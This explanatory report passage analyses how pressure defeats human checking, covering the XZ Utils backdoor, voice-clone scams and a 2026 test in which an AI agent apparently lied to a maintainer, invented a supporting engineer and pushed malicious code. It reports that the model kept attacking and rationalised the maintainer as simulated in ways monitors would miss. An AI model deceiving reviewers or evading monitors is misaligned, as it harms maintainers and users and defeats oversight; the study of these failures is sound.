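People had already used the same kind of pressure successfully on a maintainer, over a much longer period. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in late 2021. In the spring of 2022, two apparent users, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, started complaining on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer.

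Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, told Collin to be aware of his limits, and suggested handing over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan was publishing releases by the following spring. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers.

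Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. The infected releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many researchers think the same attacker invented Kumar and Ens, because neither left much trace elsewhere and both stopped writing once Collin accepted help. This evidence is circumstantial.

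| | AISI test, 2026 | XZ Utils, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | An AI agent | A person or group, still unidentified |
| What it sought | Acceptance of one change | Control over releases |
| How long it lasted | 34 hours | More than two years |
| Supporting voices | One fake engineer | Two apparent users |
| Who noticed | A student reading the proposed change | An engineer investigating slow logins |

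Collin had no reason to be afraid and had months to think, yet each step of checking became harder. Because he was tired, he was unlikely to doubt the person who was reducing his workload. The complaints also turned his attention to whether he was failing his users, which left little room to ask who Jia Tan was. If he had asked, he would have found no earlier acquaintance to consult and no known number to call. The phishing experiments in which a memory load lowered detection lasted minutes, whereas Collin had been overstretched for a long time.

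Guilt makes checking feel worse, which raises *H* in the earlier formula, *H* / (*H* + *L*). Suppose a volunteer feels that insulting an honest helper would be as bad as losing $50, and that a malicious change would cost him $200 in embarrassment and repair work. He would then check only if he thought the change had at least a 20% chance of being malicious. If he also counted $1 million of harm to the software's users, a 0.005% chance would be enough. Most of the loss from a backdoor falls on strangers, so a tired volunteer can easily forget to count it.

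AI agents may also be able to run the slow version of this attack. According to Plushcap's summary of a Socket article, an agent that does not disclose it is an AI has had changes accepted by major open-source projects and now cites them when it offers maintainers its services. The summary reports no malicious code from that agent, but it compares the approach to how Jia Tan built trust.

### Why the agent's explanation is poor evidence

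An overseer who is unsure about an agent's action can ask for its reasons, but the follow-up to the July test suggests that the answer may mislead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the worst run in a simulation, stopping just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when asked directly under the same conditions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. With a section in the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

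The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this makes monitoring harder. They note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified it. A human who reads the same reasoning before clicking "approve" is making a cue-based check, because the agent produces both the request and the case for granting it.

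The problem occurs in more than one model, but at very different rates. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and between 0% and 8% for six other models. Newer Claude models scored close to zero, but they also recognised more often that researchers were testing them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in its reasoning the model described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of samples.

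When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account. Newer models' reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. A maintainer's refusal is a practical obstacle, and it may be the only thing stopping a model like Mythos 5.

### How much people check when nothing presses them

People often check AI output very little, even when they are calm. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and most of those summaries cited three or more sources. Users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there was none.

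The 1% figure measures behaviour, so it is better evidence than surveys that ask people whether they check. It does not show how many readers should have checked, since someone who wants to know how long a film lasts loses little by trusting the summary. Google also disputed Pew's method. Still, few readers can have noticed when a summary misstated its sources, because hardly any opened one.

Users also approve agents' actions almost automatically. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission. In the Anthropic measurements mentioned earlier, published in February, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and interrupted it in 5% of its turns. People with around 750 sessions let it act without asking in more than 40% of sessions and interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, so some of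 them had switched from approving each step to supervising the agent more generally.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who refuse 7% are probably rejecting mostly harmless requests that they would have handled differently, and the 7% figure isn't evidence of how they would treat a harmful one. A company could test this by planting a few harmful requests, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners inspect.

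Reducing the number of permission requests may help more than asking people to concentrate. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Users can then give each remaining request more attention.

### What EU law expects of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk AI system should involve. High-risk systems include many of those that organisations use in hiring, lending and policing. The people who oversee them must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to do five things:

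- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These abilities correspond fairly well to the four steps of checking. Noticing anomalies and automation bias belongs to doubt, for example, and the power to override belongs to acting on the result. But Article 14 does not mention stress, fatigue, time pressure or workload. Automation bias means trusting the machine too much, so it doesn't cover an overseer who suspects that an output is wrong but approves it anyway because a manager is waiting or 200 more cases are in the queue.

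The Act also requires oversight measures to suit the context in which the organisation uses the system, and Article 26 requires the organisation to give overseers competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". A regulator could reasonably read that support to include enough time for each decision. The Act has a stricter rule for remotely identifying people by their faces or other physical features. Except in some police, border and asylum uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a requirement that does not depend on either person being calm.

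Article 14 would not have helped the people in the myNetwork case. It covers organisations that have chosen to use a high-risk system and assigned someone to watch it. Demir did not know there was an AI system to oversee. He told Reuters he thought his opponent was human because it was lying to him.

### Arrangements that protect a reviewer

Human review worked in July against a capable model that was lying to the reviewers. Part of the case for human review is that anyone can read open-source code and only one reader has to object. If 20 people each independently had a 5% chance of noticing a malicious change, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them noticed it. AISI also credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but warns that the margin was narrow in several cases. Demir found the code because he was padding out his CV, and a small project may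 go weeks without a visitor like him. The agent was also in a hurry, while Jia Tan, who was not, got past everyone who might have reviewed the code.

A second reviewer protects the first from being swayed by apparent consensus, provided the project decides whose approval counts. GitHub lets a project require approval from people it has already given editing rights, so an endorsement from a stranger like Lena Brandt would not meet the requirement. As with dual approval of payments, the second reviewer has to examine the code itself rather than rely on the first reviewer's verdict. The rule would have offered less protection at XZ Utils, where the attacker became the second maintainer. Part of the backdoor was also present only in the packaged release, so a reviewer who read only the code in the public repository would have missed that part.

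The second reviewer can be a program, which does not feel guilty or tired. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, reports that its automated reviewer flagged a malicious proposal in one of its projects within seconds. The account that submitted it had made 16 proposals across nine projects in a few days. This is the vendor's own report of a success, and it gives no rate of misses or false alarms.

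Refusing deadlines set by the requester removes another source of pressure. A project could hold every change from a newcomer for a week, regardless of claimed urgency, and publish the rule so that the maintainer can point to it. A week would have outlasted the 34-hour attempt on myNetwork. It would not have stopped the XZ Utils attacker, who had already spent more than two years on that project, but a policy that complaints do not speed anything up might have made Kumar and Ens less effective. Urgent security repairs need an exception, and an attacker will try to use it.

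Identity checks make false supporters harder to create. The agent created its accounts during a run that lasted days at most, so even a quick look at the age of Lena Brandt's account might have raised doubts. Account age is only a cue, since an attacker can prepare accounts in advance or take over old ones. Independent checks are stronger, such as contacting the engineer through her claimed employer or asking for a contributor whom an existing member has met. Strict checks would shut out honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so projects could require them only of people who ask for permission to publish releases.

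Volunteers can't easily provide these safeguards themselves, because each one takes time from someone who already has too little. A project with only one active member has nobody to do a second review. Companies that rely on such software could pay for another maintainer, which would also relieve the exhaustion that made Jia Tan's help so welcome.

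## An estimate of when checking fails and what each safeguard changes

No published experiment appears to have measured how people check a call while they believe a relative is in danger. The closest study, by Kim and colleagues, simulated a scam call with a video shown in five stages and asked viewers questions after each one. An estimate for a real distress call therefore has to combine numbers from calmer tasks with guesses.

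The chance of catching a false message by checking it is the product of the chances of completing each of the four steps. Each of these chances should be estimated only among people who completed the earlier steps.

### Error rates from nuclear plants and aircraft

Nuclear engineers have estimated rates of human error under stress since the 1970s. In human reliability analysis, they assign each task a basic error rate and raise it for conditions such as stress or haste. Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They estimate that a person who routinely checks a colleague's work misses 10% of errors with a checklist and 20% without one. Under extreme stress, they expect a trained operator to fail 25% of the time, with a range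 from 3% to 75%.

The 25% comes from two military studies. In one, 153 bomber commanders described in-flight emergencies, and 15% of the critical actions they reported didn't help or made things worse. In the other, soldiers tried to repair a radio while believing that artillery shells were landing nearby. They performed 33% worse than a calm group, largely because 8 of the 24 panicked and fled. Swain and Guttmann chose a figure between the two, since nuclear operators practise emergencies less than aircrews but know their work better than new recruits. The bomber figure is probably too low, because commanders who died could not report their mistakes.

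Two later methods give different answers. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) updates a method that multiplies error rates by up to 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and 2 for strong emotional stress. Bell and Williams raised the stress figure from 1.3 based on only a few studies, and think it may need to be higher. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes a method that multiplies error rates by 2 for high stress and 5 for extreme stress. These multipliers came from THERP, so SPAR-H's agreement with THERP does not independently confirm them. Even so, for diagnosing a fault under extreme stress, THERP gives an error rate of 25% and SPAR-H only 5%.

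All three methods describe trained staff whom nobody is trying to deceive. Their multipliers also give impossible probabilities for tasks that people usually fail. In the phishing survey, 82% of people who doubted an email took no steps outside the email to check it, and doubling that gives 164%. Multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability avoids this. The share who check then falls from 18% to 10% with the multiplier for high stress, to 4% with the one for extreme stress, and to 2% with HEART's multiplier for time pressure. These figures are guesses from a convenient method that no study has tested.

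### Three people and four steps

In the table, M marks a figure that researchers measured in the same situation, C one carried over from a related task, and A an assumption.

| Person and step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm listener: doubts, decides and acts | 100%, set by the test | 100%, set by the test | 100%, set by the test |
| Calm listener: recognises a cloned voice | 42% M | 61% M | 71% M |
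| **Calm listener: whole check** | **42%** | **61%** | **71%** |
| Employee: doubts the payment request | 18% C | 54% C | 69% C |
| Employee: decides to check | 6% C | 18% C | 50% A |
| Employee: carries out the check | 10% C | 80% C | 90% C |
| Employee: acts on the result | 50% C | 95% A | 99% A |
| **Employee: whole check** | **0.05%** | **7%** | **31%** |
| Parent: doubts the call | 10% A | 30% A | 61% C |
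| Parent: decides to check | 4% C | 10% C | 50% A |
| Parent: carries out the check | 13% C and A | 38% C and A | 87% C and A |
| Parent: acts on the result | 50% C | 95% A | 99% A |
| **Parent: whole check** | **0.03%** | **1%** | **26%** |

The listener's figures come from the listening tests with cloned voices. For the employee's doubt, the low figure is the share of staff at the manufacturing company who reported a fake phishing email, and the middle figure is the share of people in the Finnish experiment who recognised the fake. The high figure is the approximate accuracy of students who judged emails in a hurry. The employee's chance of carrying out the check is THERP's estimate for checking without written instructions. The low figure for acting on the result is based on the deepfake videos, which still influenced about half of the viewers who knew they were fake.

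A parent can complete the check only if she carries it out correctly under stress and the relative answers. The middle figure multiplies THERP's 75% success rate under extreme stress by an assumed 50% chance that the relative answers, which gives about 38%.

The low and high totals are extremes because they set every input to its worst or best value at once. Even the middle totals understate how many people keep their money, because they cover only people who take the message seriously and have to check it to discover the fraud. Many others keep their money without checking anything. They may ignore the message, hang up in irritation or have nothing to send. In the alleged $129 million fraud, probably only 1% to 3% of the targeted companies paid.

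The steps are also linked. The figures for deciding to check account for the first link because they come from people who had already doubted an email, but the figures for the later steps come from different people. A parent calm enough to start a check is probably better than average at finishing it. If that moved her chances on each of the last two steps halfway to 100%, the middle estimate of her overall chance of success would rise from 1% to 2%. Linked failures can matter more, since a threat that makes checking seem dangerous may also stop a parent from acting on a doubtful result.

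### Whether a check begins at all

The next table varies the parent's inputs between their low and high values while the others stay in the middle.

| Input that changes | Whole check, low value | Whole check, high value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Deciding to check | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Carrying out the check | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Acting on the result | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Doubting and deciding together | 0.1% | 11% |
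| Carrying out and acting together | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Deciding to check matters most, though this is partly because its range is the widest and its high value is a guess. It also matters most in a second test that does not depend on the ranges. If the parent carried out every check perfectly and always acted on it, the total would rise from 1% to 3%. If she always started a check but did it no better than before, the total would rise to 36%. For the employee, a perfect check would raise the total from 7% to 10%, and always starting one would raise it to 76%.

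The conclusion would reverse if more than about 36% of parents started a check, which is far more than the middle figures suggest. Carrying out the check and acting on it would then be the weaker half of the process, and making relatives easier to reach would help more than further prompts to be suspicious.

Listening tests can't show this, because they prompt people to doubt the voice and ask them to decide whether it is real. The results therefore depend entirely on how well people can hear a fake. Doubling a parent's chance of doubting the voice would raise her overall chance of detecting the deception only from about 1% to 2%. People may also have little room to get better at hearing fakes. In Müller and Choong's game, players who rated themselves as computer experts scored only about 4 percentage points higher than the rest, and age and native language made little difference.

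### What a voice, a passphrase and a callback prove

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The odds that a call is fake after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of how often the evidence appears in fake calls to how often it appears in genuine ones.

In the 2026 listening game, players judged 39% of clones from commercial services and 64% of genuine recordings to be real. A voice that sounds real therefore multiplies the odds that the call is fake by 0.39/0.64, or about 0.6. A listener who thought a call was 90% likely to be fake should still think it is 84% likely to be fake after hearing a voice that sounds real.

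| Evidence | How often in fake calls | How often in genuine calls | A 50% chance of a fake becomes | A 90% chance of a fake becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds real | 39% M | 64% M | 38% | 84% |
| The voice sounds fake | 61% M | 36% M | 63% | 94% |
| Wrong passphrase, never practised | 99% C | 41% C | 71% | 96% |
| Wrong passphrase, practised | 99% C | 5% A | 95% | 99% |
| The relative answers a callback and is safe | 50% A | 0.1% A | 99.8% | 99.98% |
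| Nobody answers the callback | 50% A | 100% A | 33% | 82% |

The figures for voices come from calm listeners who did not know the speakers. Judging that a voice "sounds like her" is slightly different from judging that it "sounds real", and may be weaker evidence that the voice is genuine. In the test that paired recordings of the same speaker, the typical listener accepted a genuine recording every time and a clone 83% of the time. On those figures, recognising the daughter's voice should lower the estimated probability that it is a clone only from 90% to 88%.

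These numbers are consistent with the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, which advises people not to trust the voice on the line even if it sounds like their relative.

In one script, Bhatti and colleagues asked listeners for the three-digit number on the back of a credit card. Someone who never gives that number to an incoming caller is safe from this request, however real the voice sounds.

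The starting belief also matters. No official source seems to publish the share of urgent calls for money that report a genuine emergency, so the 50% and 90% in the table are assumptions. An answered callback settles whether the call was genuine for almost any starting belief.

### Four safeguards and their costs

Each safeguard below replaces ordinary checking. The listener's task involves no payment. The listener's passphrase and callback figures are based on a calm person who is free to reply to whoever sent the clip, and on THERP's 1% error rate for hands-on checks.

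| Safeguard | Inputs for the employee | Inputs for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Passphrase or private question | Asks 41% A; impostor fails 99% C; employee refuses 95% A | Asks 41% A; impostor fails 99% C; parent refuses 70% A |
| Callback rule | Starts 70% C; check works 90% C; stops payment 95% A | Starts 25% A; check works 53% C and A; stops payment 95% A |
| 24-hour payment hold | Covers the payment 80% A; truth emerges in time 20% A; cancels 95% A | Covers the payment 50% A; truth emerges in time 95% A; cancels 95% A |
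| Automatic block on cloned voices | Request uses a clone 10% A; detector catches it 76% C | Call uses a clone 50% A; detector catches it 76% C |

The 70% estimate for starting a workplace callback could easily be wrong. Swain and Guttmann estimate that plant staff fail to start a check only once in 1,000 times but ignore written maintenance procedures 30% of the time. The second figure is a safer guide to a rule that busy people may resent. They also describe an assembler who had to tighten a part to a set force while an inspector watched. The inspector, a friend, asked the assembler what the force should be. The assembler then looked at the inspector instead of the meter, and the inspector approved the work. An employee who phones a number supplied by the criminal makes the inspector's mistake of relying on the person being checked for information needed to do the check.

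The parent's 53% allows for calls to two people. Under THERP's "doubling rule", a person's chance of error doubles after each failed attempt when time pressure is severe. The first call then succeeds 38% of the time, and the second, if needed, 25% of the time.

| Safeguard | Calm listener catches the fake | Employee catches the fake | Parent catches the fake | Effect on 100 genuine emergency calls to a parent |
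|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 7% | 1% | Up to 3 delayed by a phone call |
| Passphrase | 99% | 39% | 28% | 12 refused if nobody has practised, 1 if everyone has |
| Callback rule | 99% | 60% | 13% | 25 delayed, some for longer because nobody answers |
| 24-hour hold | 61% (nothing to hold) | 15% | 45% | 50 delayed by up to a day |
| Automatic block | 94% | 8% | 38% | 1 cut off |

The callback rule works best for the employee, but a passphrase works better for the parent, who may be afraid to hang up.

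The hold works best for the parent, because deceptive distress calls are usually exposed within hours, and poorly for the employee, whose deception may last a week. The delay may also help the parent think. After a major reactor accident, Swain and Guttmann expect an operator's error rate to fall from 90% at five minutes to 10% at half an hour, but to stay at 25% if the severe stress continues. They call this curve speculative because no such accident had happened.

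These results depend heavily on a few guesses. The passphrase would catch 7% of fakes if 10% of parents remembered to ask for it, and 55% if 80% did. The hold's result would fall to 9% if it covered a tenth of the payments that criminals request, and rise to 90% if it covered them all. A bank or a government can widen a hold without asking a frightened person to do anything.

The block's 38% is the least certain figure for the parent, because nobody knows how many distress calls use a clone and the detector wasn't tested on crying callers. The block's cost in the table also assumes that it runs only on urgent calls for money.

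Whether a hold is worth its delays depends on the share of urgent calls for money that are fake, a figure this estimate lacks. If 90 of every 100 such calls were fake, a hold would stop about 41 frauds and delay 5 real emergencies. If only 10 were fake, it would stop about 5 frauds and delay 45 emergencies. The value of a passphrase that the family practises depends much less on this share, because a passphrase rarely turns away a genuine relative.

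Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. For people who are uneasy about hanging up to call back, the FTC suggests asking a private question instead. If the two checks failed independently, a parent who had prepared both would catch about 37% of fakes, but the same fear can prevent both. THERP's rule for highly dependent tasks puts the chance of a second failure halfway between its usual value and certainty, which lowers the estimate to 33%, not much better than the passphrase alone.

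Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that this rule never had a documented basis. They estimated the dependence between eight pairs of tasks from student operators' errors on a reactor simulator. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with the 50% that THERP uses for high dependence, but each was based on only one or two trials in which both tasks failed.

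A passphrase and a payment hold are less likely to fail together, since the hold doesn't depend on the parent's state of mind. If their failures were independent, the two would catch about 61% of fakes. But a caller who persuades a parent to accept an excuse for the missing passphrase may also persuade her not to cancel the payment before the hold ends.
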